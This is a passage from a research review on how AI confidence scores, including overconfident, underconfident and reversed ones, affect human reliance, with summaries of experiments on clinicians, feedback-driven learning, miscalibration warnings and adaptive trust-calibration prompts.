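The interaction between advice correctness and confidence was negative, which is a bigger problem for the prediction than its p-value of 0.066. After adjustment for features such as time pressure and complexity, the odds of a correct decision when the advice was wrong were 1.85 times as high with high confidence as with low confidence (p = 0.213). When the advice was right, the odds with high confidence were about 0.57 times those with low confidence (1.85 × 0.31). This pattern is the opposite of the prediction and of the raw percentages in the table.

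The most likely explanation is that there are too few scenarios. As with the logic puzzles, each scenario had a fixed combination of features, so one with confidently wrong advice might also be harder or more rushed than one with hesitantly wrong advice. With only 24 scenarios and six features, the adjustments can reverse a raw difference of five points. The large number of participants doesn't fix this. The study is therefore weak evidence either way on whether confidently wrong advice is harmful.

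### Clinicians

Professionals might be harder to mislead than volunteers solving logic puzzles, because they can check a score against their own knowledge. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (Sümer, Huber and colleagues, 2025) tested 31 medical geneticists on 18 photographs of children's faces. Each child had one of five genetic syndromes or none. The geneticists diagnosed each child, saw the probabilities from a real image classifier, and diagnosed again. Thirteen of them also saw maps of the parts of the face that had influenced the classifier.

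The researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier was right on 12 and wrong on six. When it was right, the geneticists' accuracy rose by 19 points with probabilities alone and by 15 points with the maps. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by about 21 points in both groups. Wrong answers lowered accuracy slightly more than right answers raised it, and the overall gain was small, at 6 points with probabilities alone and 3 points with the maps. At these rates, a classifier that was right on about 53% of cases would not improve the accuracy of geneticists who saw only the probabilities.

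The classifier misdiagnosed one child with Kabuki syndrome as having 22q11.2 deletion syndrome, with 89.5% confidence. Sümer and colleagues suggest that such overconfidence may mislead clinicians, but they didn't vary the scores, so we can't tell whether the geneticists would have rejected the same wrong diagnosis at 55%. A specialist on the team found the photograph difficult and thought the child's nose resembled those seen in 22q11.2 deletion syndrome, so the cases that classifiers get wrong may simply be the ones that people get wrong too.

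Another experiment shows that clinicians can follow a model even when its errors are visible. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that researchers trained to estimate age from chest X-rays but presented to clinicians as a pneumonia detector. The model highlighted features irrelevant to pneumonia, such as bone density, but some clinicians still accepted its diagnosis. Clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 points with the biased model. This drop measures the overall effect of systematically wrong advice, so it doesn't isolate the effect of confidence.

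In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 clinicians in the United States, mostly radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant with help from a real model that was right 81% of the time. They counted a score of 90% or more as high and anything below as low. Compared with showing the model's diagnosis without a score, low scores reduced the clinicians' trust in the AI by 0.16 and their agreement with it by 0.19 on a five-point scale, and made them take longer. High scores had no significant effect on trust, agreement or time. The clinicians seem to have expected high scores and reacted mainly to signs of doubt. If so, hesitantly right answers would be a more harmful error for them than confidently wrong ones.

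Rezaeian and colleagues also report that high scores lowered diagnostic accuracy, which they attribute to over-reliance, but this finding is hard to trust. The estimated effect is −0.015 (p = 0.020) for high scores and −0.087 (p = 0.675) for low scores. An effect almost six times as large should have a much higher p-value only if its estimate was far noisier, and the two p-values may have been swapped. Even if the finding is right, the loss is only 1.5 points. Because the clinicians used the versions of the system in a fixed order, practice or tiredness could also account for it.

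People can also judge a case correctly but act wrongly on it, or the reverse. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), 20 trainee radiologists read breast images alongside wrong AI estimates of the patient's risk. They gave each case a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and chose what to do next. Among the cases that they categorised correctly, they still changed the management plan to follow the wrong estimate in 19.4%. The reverse, a wrong category with the right plan, occurred in 4.3%, so recording only the category would have missed most of the harm.

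Skill seems to protect people to some extent. The more advanced trainees' odds of following a wrong estimate were less than a tenth of the others' odds. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) reviews 13 studies that separated right from wrong advice. Wrong advice often made diagnoses worse, but experts were less likely to follow it. In the earlier table, users who are right 90% of the time lose 17 right answers per 100 confidently wrong AI answers. That probably overstates the loss for experts, who have more right answers to lose but give them up less often.

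This protection may not extend to the effect of the confidence itself. Mizrak and colleagues expected the people who did best on their assessment to be less susceptible to confidently wrong advice. They instead estimated that high confidence harmed the better performers slightly more, although that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.111).

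## Whether users notice miscalibration and can learn to correct for it

Users can correct for a uniform shift in an AI's scores only if they notice it, and in the city-photo experiment few people did. After the ten practice photos, Li and colleagues described the three kinds of AI and asked participants which one they had used. Only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI (26%) and 12 of the 42 with the underconfident AI (29%) answered correctly, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Most people in both groups thought the scores were appropriate, which is consistent with all three groups reporting similar trust.

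### What ten photos can reveal

These results are unsurprising, because ten photos are far too few. Suppose a participant could check every answer and wanted to know whether an AI that claims 80% accuracy is right only 70% of the time. A reasonable test would wrongly flag only 5% of AIs that are right 80% of the time and catch 80% of those that are right 70% of the time.

After n answers, the observed share of right answers varies around the true share with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). That is 0.400/√n for an AI that is right 80% of the time and 0.458/√n for one that is right 70% of the time. To meet both requirements, the cut-off must be 1.645 standard deviations below 80% and 0.842 above 70%, and these two distances have to add up to the ten-point gap:

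$$\frac{1.645 \times 0.400}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{0.842 \times 0.458}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.10$$

This gives √n = 10.4, so the participant needs about 110 checked answers, or about 140 for the underconfident AI, which claimed 60%. Larger gaps take fewer answers to detect. If an AI is right 70% of the time, it takes about 480 answers to notice the gap when it claims 75%, and about 20 when it claims 90%.

After ten checked answers, a participant would have seen the AI get seven right. An AI that is right 80% of the time gets seven or fewer out of ten about a third of the time, so this result is only weak evidence that its accuracy is below 80%.

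Participants could only see how often the AI agreed with them. If a participant is right 65% of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's, they will agree with an AI that is 70% accurate on about 51% of photos and with one that is 80% accurate on about 56%. It takes roughly 675 photos to tell those rates apart. Participants could learn more from photos they were certain about, but those were probably easy ones, where the AI may rarely make mistakes.

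"Well-calibrated" was therefore a sensible answer for someone with no evidence either way. It also fits how people treat human advisers. According to *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, people prefer more confident advisers because they assume that confidence is a good sign of accuracy, and they pay attention to calibration when information about accuracy is readily available. The best hint that people can detect miscalibration unaided comes from the logic-puzzle study, where they rated advice as slightly more useful when its confidence matched its accuracy, but the mix of confidence labels may explain that difference.

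### Fifty trials with feedback

People can learn to correct for miscalibrated confidence scores when they see the right answer every time. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people recruited online 50 trials each. In each trial, participants watched coloured dots for one second and saw the AI's choice of the most common colour and its confidence score. They then judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgement was correct. The colours were equally common, so participants had to rely on the score.

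The AI was right half the time in every group, and only the confidence scores differed. In the standard group, right answers typically had scores around 73% and wrong ones around 27%. In the overconfident group these figures were 88% and 50%, and in the underconfident group they were 50% and 12%. In the reversed group, right answers had the low scores and wrong answers the high ones.

| Scores | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
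| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end of the trials, people shown overconfident or underconfident AI scores did as well as people shown standard ones. At first, the overconfident group accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 48% in the standard group. In the last ten trials, the two groups accepted 19% and 18%.

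Reversed scores were much harder to learn to correct for. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if they judged no more than 60% of the last 20 trials correctly, which was true of 44% of the reversed group and under 15% of each other group. The reversed group's average of 69% therefore mixes people who worked out the pattern with people who were still close to guessing.

### A model of the learning

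Li and Steyvers fitted a model to each person's judgements. It assumes that people convert the AI's score c into their own estimate v of how likely the AI is to be right. The conversion is a straight line in log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w \,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The intercept b is baseline trust. If it is positive, the person expects the AI to be right more than half the time when its score is 50%. The slope w is sensitivity to the score. If it is 0, the person ignores the score, and if it is negative, the person trusts the AI less as the score rises. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 treats each score as the AI's actual chance of being right.

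After each trial, the person compares their estimate with the result g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both numbers:

$$b \leftarrow b + \alpha_b\,(g - v), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w\,(g - v)\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists developed to describe learning from rewards. The learning rates α set the size of each step and can differ for right and wrong answers.

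For example, a typical person in the overconfident group starts with baseline trust b = 0.62 and sensitivity w of about 0.6. The AI gives an answer with a score of 60%, which has log-odds of 0.41, so the person's estimate has log-odds of 0.62 + 0.6 × 0.41 = 0.86, or 70%. The answer is wrong, so the error is 0 − 0.70 = −0.70. The group's learning rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w, so baseline trust falls by 0.46 × 0.70 = 0.32 and sensitivity hardly changes. Next, the AI gives a right answer with a score of 90%, and the learning rates are 0.29 for b and 0.55 for w.

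| | b | w | Expected accuracy at a score of 60% | Expected accuracy at a score of 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 0.62 | 0.60 | 70% | 87% |
| After a wrong answer at 60% | 0.30 | 0.59 | 63% | 83% |
| After a right answer at 90% | 0.35 | 0.79 | 66% | 89% |

A wrong answer lowered a person's trust in every score, while a right answer widened the difference in trust between high and low scores. Over 50 trials, average baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 in the overconfident group and rose from 0.57 to 2.5 in the underconfident group. Sensitivity to the scores rose to between 2.7 and 2.9 in the standard, overconfident and underconfident groups.

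The model matched 75% of individual judgements. Li and Steyvers conclude from the learning rates that people learn most from the most informative mistakes. In the overconfident group, for instance, baseline trust moved more after wrong answers, which they explain as a rapid loss of trust after confident errors. But this AI made very few confident errors. Its wrong answers had scores centred on 50%, and only about 1% of them had scores of 80% or more. The low learning rate for sensitivity after wrong answers is also hard to interpret. The log-odds of a 50% score are zero, so after scores near 50% the rule barely changes the sensitivity w whatever the learning rate, and the data give little information about that rate.

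In the reversed group, the non-learners' sensitivity to the score ended at 0.01, so they had stopped using the score but never learned to read it in reverse. The learners' sensitivity ended at −2.15. Learners also had much higher learning rates for sensitivity, at 0.50 against 0.015 after wrong answers. This partly restates the result, since anyone who learned the reversed pattern must have changed their sensitivity a lot. It is more informative that learners and non-learners had similar learning rates for baseline trust, because this means the non-learners were responding to feedback but not connecting it with the score.

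### How far this carries over

The scores in this experiment separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. In the overconfident group, the best strategy was to accept every answer with a score above roughly 75%, and someone who did that would judge 97% of trials correctly. Real scores separate right and wrong answers far less well, so even a perfect learner gains less from them.

The standard scores were also miscalibrated in the sense used here. Their average of 50% matched the AI's accuracy, but answers scored 60% were right about 96% of the time, and the way the scores were generated implies an ECE of about 0.25. All four groups therefore had to learn which scores went with right answers. Finding one cut-off is easier than learning that answers scored 80% are right 70% of the time. Based on group averages, people with the overconfident AI ended up treating a score of about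 66% as even odds, so they still trusted the scores a little too much.

An AI with 50% accuracy also makes about 25 mistakes in 50 trials, compared with about five for an AI with 90% accuracy. By the earlier calculation, telling 90% accuracy from a claimed 95% takes about 150 checked answers. The overconfident AI in the dot experiment overstated its accuracy by about 18 percentage points on average. A user could detect this in about 40 trials, even without noticing that high scores went with right answers. In the photo experiment, where the gap was ten points, 50 checked answers would reveal the overconfidence only about 43% of the time.

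Li and Steyvers mention that their participants couldn't form an opinion of their own, as most real users can. That could make learning easier, because users can sometimes see for themselves that the AI is wrong. It could also make it harder, because users then have to learn when to prefer the AI's answer to their own. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, analyse this mathematically. If a user has four levels of confidence and the AI shows 13 different scores, there are 52 combinations, and the best decision could differ for each. They prove that in the worst case, the total loss while learning, compared with always making the best decision, grows at least in proportion to

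$$\sqrt{|H| \cdot |B| \cdot T}$$

where |H| is the number of confidence levels the user has, |B| is the number of scores the AI shows and T is the number of decisions. So a user with four times as many combinations loses at least twice as much in the worst case.

The problem is easier when the predicted outcome never becomes less likely as either the user's confidence or the AI's rises. The user then needs only one cut-off for each level of their own confidence, and the number of different AI scores no longer affects the difficulty. Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this by running learning algorithms on data from two earlier experiments with people. Algorithms that looked for cut-offs learned faster than one that treated every combination of user and AI confidence separately, except in a task about predicting incomes. People may learn differently from these algorithms, but the results suggest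 that the dot experiment was an unusually easy case because participants had only the AI's score to consider.

### When nobody reveals the right answer

The dot experiment gave feedback within seconds, and Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without feedback. The study varied the accuracy of the advice rather than a confidence score, and it used the largest possible difference in accuracy.

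In their third experiment, 420 students answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and received advice on five of them. Some students discussed these five with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, the assistant was either always right or always wrong. In the fifth, it argued for a wrong answer to a question that the student had answered correctly and felt very sure about. Half the students saw the correct answer after each conversation.

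| Students who accepted the wrong answer in the fifth conversation | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

When students got feedback, the assistant's record strongly affected whether they accepted its wrong answer. Without feedback, they accepted the wrong answer from an assistant that had been wrong four times out of four at least as often as from one that had always been right, though the 10-point difference could easily be chance. But the students who had learned from feedback that the assistant was reliable were the most likely to accept its one wrong answer.

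An earlier experiment without feedback, on questions that students were unsure about, gave the same result. Assistants that had been right in all, half or none of the first four conversations persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of students, respectively. Students did rate the always-right assistant as wrong less often (3.0 on a seven-point scale, against 4.0 for each of the others), so they had noticed a difference, but it didn't change what they did. In the photo experiment, by contrast, behaviour differed but trust ratings were similar.

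These experiments may understate what people can learn without feedback. Jones and colleagues cite two studies in which people adjusted to a human adviser's quality on their own. In one, advisers estimated the dates of historical events, and Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have noticed absurd guesses or very wide ranges. A choice between two options gives fewer such clues, and a fluent argument can make a wrong answer sound plausible. Jones and colleagues also had the assistant agree with each student in exactly half of the first four conversations, so students couldn't judge it by agreement. Four conversations is also very few to learn from. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also gave no feedback and found no learning overall.

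Missing feedback can change reliance even when the advice is good. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people sound AI advice on a series of personal finance decisions and never told them whether they or the AI had been right. People who considered themselves experts accepted the advice less often as the decisions went on. The researchers attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing the advice against one's own judgement. The decline was smaller when the AI gave advice on only some of the decisions.

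Many professionals work without quick feedback. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research showing that physicians often don't find out whether their diagnoses were right, and that financial advisers may wait months or years to see how an investment turns out. Jones and colleagues add that outcomes often have several causes, so someone whose job application fails can't tell whether the AI's advice on the cover letter was to blame.

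Most experiments on AI advice don't give participants feedback on outcomes. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies and found only 10 that did. Compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, the two together performed 0.34 standard deviations better in studies with feedback than in studies without it, but this estimate is very uncertain (95% credible interval −0.01 to 0.69). Among studies in which the AI explained its answers, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone when there was no feedback (−0.31) and tended to do better when there was (0.30).

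None of the 74 studies varied feedback within a single experiment, so other differences between them could explain the gap between studies with and without feedback. Berger and colleagues also looked at three studies that had published results for every trial. Participants learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from. All of this evidence compares feedback with no feedback, and none of it tests feedback that arrives a month later.

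### Feedback that depends on the decision

Users sometimes get feedback on only some of their decisions, because the outcome depends on what they do. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give the examples of a doctor, who finds out whether a treatment helps a patient only by giving it, and a bank, which finds out whether a customer will default only by granting the loan. Underconfidence may therefore be harder to discover than overconfidence, because users who reject good advice often never learn that it was good, while those who follow bad advice see it fail.

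The asymmetry depends on what the AI recommends, as the loan example shows.

| AI's prediction | Error in the score | Mistake the loan officer may make | Does the officer find out? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will repay | Too high | Lends to someone who defaults | Yes |
| Will repay | Too low | Refuses someone who would have repaid | No |
| Won't repay | Too high | Refuses someone who would have repaid | No |
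| Won't repay | Too low | Lends to someone who defaults | Yes |

The officer doesn't learn about mistakes that end in a refusal, whether the score was too high or too low. Underconfidence is harder to notice than overconfidence when following the AI means doing something, such as giving a drug or sending a report that a language model wrote, and the reverse is true when following it means doing nothing. This asymmetry disappears in tasks such as the photo experiment, where someone could reveal the right answer, because the answer shows whether the AI was right even if the user rejected its advice.

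In the earlier example, the AI is right on 80% of cases in one half and 60% in the other, and the user is right 70% of the time. If the AI's scores are 15 points too high, the user follows it every time and sees every result. By the earlier test, about 57 results on answers scored 75% would be enough to show that only 60% of them are right. If the scores are 15 points too low and the user sees results only for advice they follow, they never follow the AI, so they get no evidence that the scores are wrong and keep losing five points of accuracy.

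People with the underconfident AI in the photo experiment still took its answer in about 40% of disagreements, so they would sometimes see whether it was right. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that getting less evidence, rather than none, is enough to bias people's beliefs. In the basic pattern, which psychologists call the hot stove effect, people who overestimate an option keep choosing it and find out that they were wrong, while people who underestimate it choose it less often and keep their low opinion.

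In Denrell's example, an option pays zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. Ten more results largely correct a lucky start, but one more result does little to correct an unlucky one. Across many learners, the final average is −0.14, and about 59% of learners underestimate the option. Even among learners who update their beliefs perfectly, and so are right on average, most still underestimate it. The bias fades with experience, so it matters most for new users and rare decisions.

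The closest experiment, in *Why So Cynical?*, is about trusting other people. Participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in a game with money. They greatly underestimated how many strangers were trustworthy. Participants became less cynical if they learned what every stranger would have done, including those they had not trusted. Those who learned this only about the strangers they trusted, or who got no feedback, did not improve in the same way. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment with AI confidence scores.

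Two studies of AI suggest that early experience can have lasting effects. *Missing Pieces* (2024) followed gig drivers who used an AI decision aid at work. Their trust in it at the end depended only on how accurate they had thought its estimate was on the first day. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that people's caution after the AI made confident mistakes also lasted, even though their betting game showed people the result of every question. Outside an experiment, people who lose trust may stop seeing the results that could restore it.

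Users can get that evidence by checking some of the advice they reject. In the example with scores 15 points too low, the user would need to check about 56 rejected answers scored at 65% to establish that 80% of them are right.

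## What happens when users are told the scores are off

Most users won't take the time to check advice they have rejected, so when a developer already knows that an AI's scores are too high or too low, telling users seems simpler. Li and colleagues tested this in their second experiment, with 126 new participants and the same three versions of the AI, each still right on 70% of the photos.

Only the practice phase changed. Before the ten practice photos, participants read a statement that their AI was unconfident, well-calibrated or overconfident, with a short explanation. They had to spend at least ten seconds on the page and tick a box to confirm they understood it. After each practice photo they learned whether their final answer was right, and after the last one they saw their own accuracy and the AI's. They again got no feedback on the 30 main photos.

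This time, 74% to 76% of the people with a miscalibrated AI correctly identified the problem, up from 26% to 29%. The increase is partly because they remembered what they had read a few minutes earlier. Their decisions improved very little.

| | Underconfident AI, no warning | Underconfident AI, warning | Overconfident AI, no warning | Overconfident AI, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adoption rate | 40.5% | 44.9% | 69.6% | 46.1% |
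| Misuse rate | 29.6% | 32.1% | 41.3% | 31.6% |
| Disuse rate | 83.3% | 80.3% | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| Accuracy increase (points) | 6.5 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 8.0 |
| Trust in the AI's predictions (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 4.4 |

With the overconfident AI, misuse fell by about ten points (p = 0.006), but disuse rose by seven (p = 0.003). The accuracy gain differed by 0.8 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.62). Using the same conversion into photos as before, each person gave up about 1.7 right answers instead of 3.5, but corrected about 4.1 mistakes instead of 5.6. With the underconfident AI, none of the four behavioural measures changed significantly.

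People who were warned about the overconfidence still gained 4.5 points less than people with the calibrated AI (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 7.8), almost the same shortfall as without the warning. Nearly all of the shortfall without the warning came from right answers that people gave up, while all of the shortfall with it came from mistakes they failed to correct.

### Distrust that spreads

Li and colleagues think distrust of the scores spread to the predictions. Trust in the scores fell in both miscalibrated groups, which was reasonable, but trust in the predictions also fell, even though the AI's accuracy had not changed and participants had just seen how accurate it was. The researchers suggest that people judge an AI as they would a colleague, so overconfidence looks like arrogance and underconfidence like a lack of skill.

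Their statistical evidence for this is fairly weak. Participants who trusted the scores less also trusted the predictions less (a correlation of 0.65), and those who trusted the predictions less rejected more correct answers (0.35). Both trust ratings came from one questionnaire, though, and someone who likes the AI will probably rate everything about it highly.

The underconfident group gives better evidence that participants distrusted the AI rather than mentally correcting its scores. If they had corrected the scores, they would have followed this AI more, since a score of 60% meant it was right about 70% of the time and they were right only 65% of the time on their own. Their adoption rate rose by only four points (p = 0.39). Results from the overconfident group can't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict that people will follow the AI less.

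The two warned groups had adoption rates only 1.3 points apart, although one saw scores averaging 60% and the other 80%. Among people who received no warning, the same difference in scores changed adoption by 29 points. Participants seem to have taken either warning as a sign of a bad AI and largely stopped using the scores.

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) mentions earlier studies in which other attempts to reduce over-reliance had similar side effects, backfiring or moving users to under-reliance.

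### Three aids at once

Participants received a label, feedback on each practice photo and an accuracy report together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. People with the calibrated AI got the same feedback and report, but their label said that the scores were fine. They gained 12.5 points, compared with 11.9 in the first experiment, so the feedback and report didn't damage trust by themselves. This suggests that the label did. But a wrong answer at 85% confidence may damage trust more in someone who has just read that the AI is overconfident, and testing that would require varying the three aids separately.

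The label also gave the direction of the error but not its size, and the example that came with it was misleading. It described an overconfident AI that claims 90% and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. If a participant who is right 65% of the time sees a score of 80%, subtracting the real gap of ten points leaves 70%, so they should take the AI's answer. Subtracting the example's 20 points leaves 60%, which would lead them to keep their own answer instead.

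Participants could have worked out the real gap between the scores and the AI's accuracy, because the accuracy report told them how often the AI had been right. But they would have had to remember and average the scores, then apply the difference to each new photo. Li and Steyvers found that people can learn such a correction from 50 trials with feedback, but participants here had ten.

Warnings about an AI's limitations have had weak effects elsewhere too. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK each viewed 15 images of skin lesions. Each image came with a real model's melanoma score, a rating of how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy, but never learned which predictions were right.

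Before rating the system's predictions, one group saw examples showing that slightly rotating or blurring an image could change the prediction a lot. Their ratings of individual predictions differed somewhat, but not consistently, from those of a group that had seen no examples. The two groups' general trust in the system didn't differ once the researchers controlled for how trusting people were to begin with.

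Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the information they got beforehand. The set of 15 images explained about 31% of the variation in how far people's trust in the predictions was from the AI's actual performance, and the information added about 3%. But actual performance differed between the sets, so this distance would have varied from set to set even if everyone had trusted every prediction at 70%. In the raw trust ratings, the set of images explained 6.4% of the variation and the information added 5.4%, so the two mattered about equally.

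In the same study, participants' ratings of their trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy were strongly correlated (0.87 to 0.93). People who barely separate these ideas may also find it hard to doubt a score without doubting the answer beside it, which could help explain why distrust spreads.

### Correcting the score or stating the error

Li and colleagues argue that the real solution is to show calibrated scores in the first place, for example by temperature scaling. In their first experiment, calibrated scores added about five points of accuracy, whereas warning people about miscalibrated scores added less than one.

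The best score for helping people decide may not be the best one for training them, though. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) used AI output to train people's own judgement. One group of 100 saw an overly conservative AI's original probabilities, and another 100 saw recalibrated ones. The paper reports that the miscalibrated AI improved people's calibration.

If the software can't correct the scores, a developer could tell users how large the error is, with a message such as "this AI's scores are about ten points too high". There seems to be no published test of such a message. It would work only if every score were off by the same amount. The AI in the 60/40 example, which is right on 75% of its 90% answers and 60% of its 60% answers, is overconfident by nine points on average. A user who is right 55% of the time and subtracts nine from every score would read 60% as 51%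 and reject answers that are better than their own. A separate correction for each score would avoid this, but the developer could then just display the corrected scores.

*Beyond Predictions* comes closest to testing these options. The researchers asked 272 people to judge whether individuals in California earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right on 32 of the 40 main questions, and participants learned after each decision whether they had been right.

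| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer, after reading that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The answer and its confidence score | 82.5% |
| The answer, the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Stating the overall accuracy hardly helped, which makes sense because it is the same for every question. The figure for similar people is the share of past predictions that were right in a group of comparable cases. It works as a kind of corrected score, but it did no better than the ordinary confidence score.

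But this wasn't a fair test of correction, because the researchers selected questions for which the two figures were either both above 80% or both below it. On four of the AI's eight wrong answers, both figures were misleadingly high, so the alternative figure could not reveal the overconfidence.

### Hiding the score

The same table includes some evidence on the effect of hiding the score. People who saw confidence scores did 3.5 points better than people who saw only the AI's answer, although half of the AI's wrong answers came with scores that were too high. The difference is about two standard errors, so it is only just distinguishable from chance. Compared with people who saw no score, those who saw scores were more likely to accept an overconfident wrong answer and less likely to accept a wrong answer with a suitably low score.

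*Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of interface designs, also found that showing the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and resist it when it was wrong. But in Zhang and colleagues' census experiment, as summarised by Nizri and colleagues, confidence scores helped people adjust their trust but weren't enough to improve joint decisions. One possible reason is that people were ten points less accurate than the AI in the census task but only two points less accurate in *Beyond Predictions*.

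The threshold model shows who would gain if a bad score were hidden. Suppose the AI is right on 80% of cases in one half and 60% in the other, and users see no scores but know it is right 70% of the time overall.

| User alone | Scores 15 points too high | Scores 15 points too low | Scores hidden | Calibrated scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 70% | 65% | 70% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 75% |
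| 90% | 85% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Hiding the scores protects strong users from the AI's overconfidence and weak users from its underconfidence. It doesn't help users who are about as good as the AI, and it prevents them from recovering five points by learning to read the shifted scores. The approach also depends on users knowing the AI's overall accuracy, which they can rarely work out without feedback.

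### Prompts that respond to the user

A warning given before the task goes to every user, including those who already rely on the AI sensibly. The alternative is to monitor each user and step in only when their reliance looks wrong. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) is an early test of this approach. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and, at each checkpoint, either let the drone look for potholes automatically or inspected the photo themselves.

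The software infers trust from whether a person chooses automatic or manual inspection. Someone who chooses automatic inspection presumably thinks it is better than their own. They are over-trusting it if it is worse, and someone who chooses manual inspection when the automatic one is better is under-trusting it. The method therefore needs the real success rates of both the person and the machine, but no questionnaire.

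The drone's automatic inspection was right 90% of the time at the first six checkpoints. Then a thunderstorm began and its accuracy dropped to 50%, while people who inspected the photos themselves were right about 86% of the time. An on-screen indicator showed the drop throughout. Four groups also got a cue if they kept choosing the automatic inspection: a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone, or a text balloon reading "This choice might not be a good idea." A fifth group got no cue.

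People without a cue inspected manually 15% of the time in good weather and 22% in the storm, a difference that could be due to chance. So an accurate display of the machine's reliability did little to change their behavior. With the text message, the manual rate rose from 17% to 63%. The other three cues produced rates between 37% and 42%, which weren't significantly higher than the rate without a cue.

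The effect on performance is less certain. During the storm, the text group was right at 72% of checkpoints and the group without a cue at 60%, but accuracy didn't differ significantly across the five groups (p = 0.18). The text group scored better on a measure of how well people told roads with potholes from roads without them (p = 0.04). Of the 194 people who started, 78 flew off course and ran out of time, which left between 18 and 29 per group. The experiment tested only over-trust.

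A follow-up, *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (2023), replaced the fixed rule with a model trained to predict a person's reliance from their history with the AI. The idea is that an AI failure on one task should affect a person's reliance more on similar tasks than on different ones.

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) tested prompts meant to increase reliance and prompts meant to reduce it. Participants answered 30 questions with a simulated AI's help. After each question, they saw the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Laypeople answered science questions with either a calibrated or an overconfident AI. The overconfident AI's scores were about eight points too high on average and 15 points too high at the top of the scale. Doctors used a calibrated AI to diagnose patients.

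Trust strongly affected the doctors' decisions. They accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

When a participant's trust fell below 5, the AI added an explanation supporting its answer. This reduced under-reliance at those moments by 13% to 31%, depending on the task. The largest improvements came with the overconfident AI, which also produced the most moments of low trust. Such explanations might also help in the photo experiment, where warned participants needed a reason to reconsider the AI's answers. Explaining every answer worked less well and lowered the doctors' accuracy.

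When trust rose above 8, the AI gave reasons why its answer might be wrong, which reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. A forced ten-second pause at those moments also helped. When trust was low, a ten-second message saying that the AI was thinking did not help.

The results also held with a real language model, the small Llama 3.1 8B. At moments of low or high trust, participants were right 67.8% of the time with the adapted explanations and 58.4% without them. However, the explanations can change people's later trust, so the low-trust moments in the two groups may involve different kinds of people and questions, which weakens these comparisons. With 20 or 30 participants per group, a few individuals could also strongly affect the results.

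Visible flaws in an answer may also prompt users to question it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the accompanying explanation contradicted itself. The paper proposes highlighting such contradictions automatically. Unlike a general warning, a highlighted contradiction gives users no reason to distrust other answers.

Adaptive prompts that depend on trust ratings are hard to use because few people will rate their trust after every question. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer the ratings from the record of right and wrong answers. The best of their five methods reached a correlation of 0.51 with the real ratings, and none reliably identified when trust was low or high.

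*CRiDiT* (2026), a system for testing such prompts, subtracts an estimate of the AI's trustworthiness from an estimate of the user's trust. If the gap exceeds a threshold in either direction, the system shows a warning and instructs the language model to change its behaviour.

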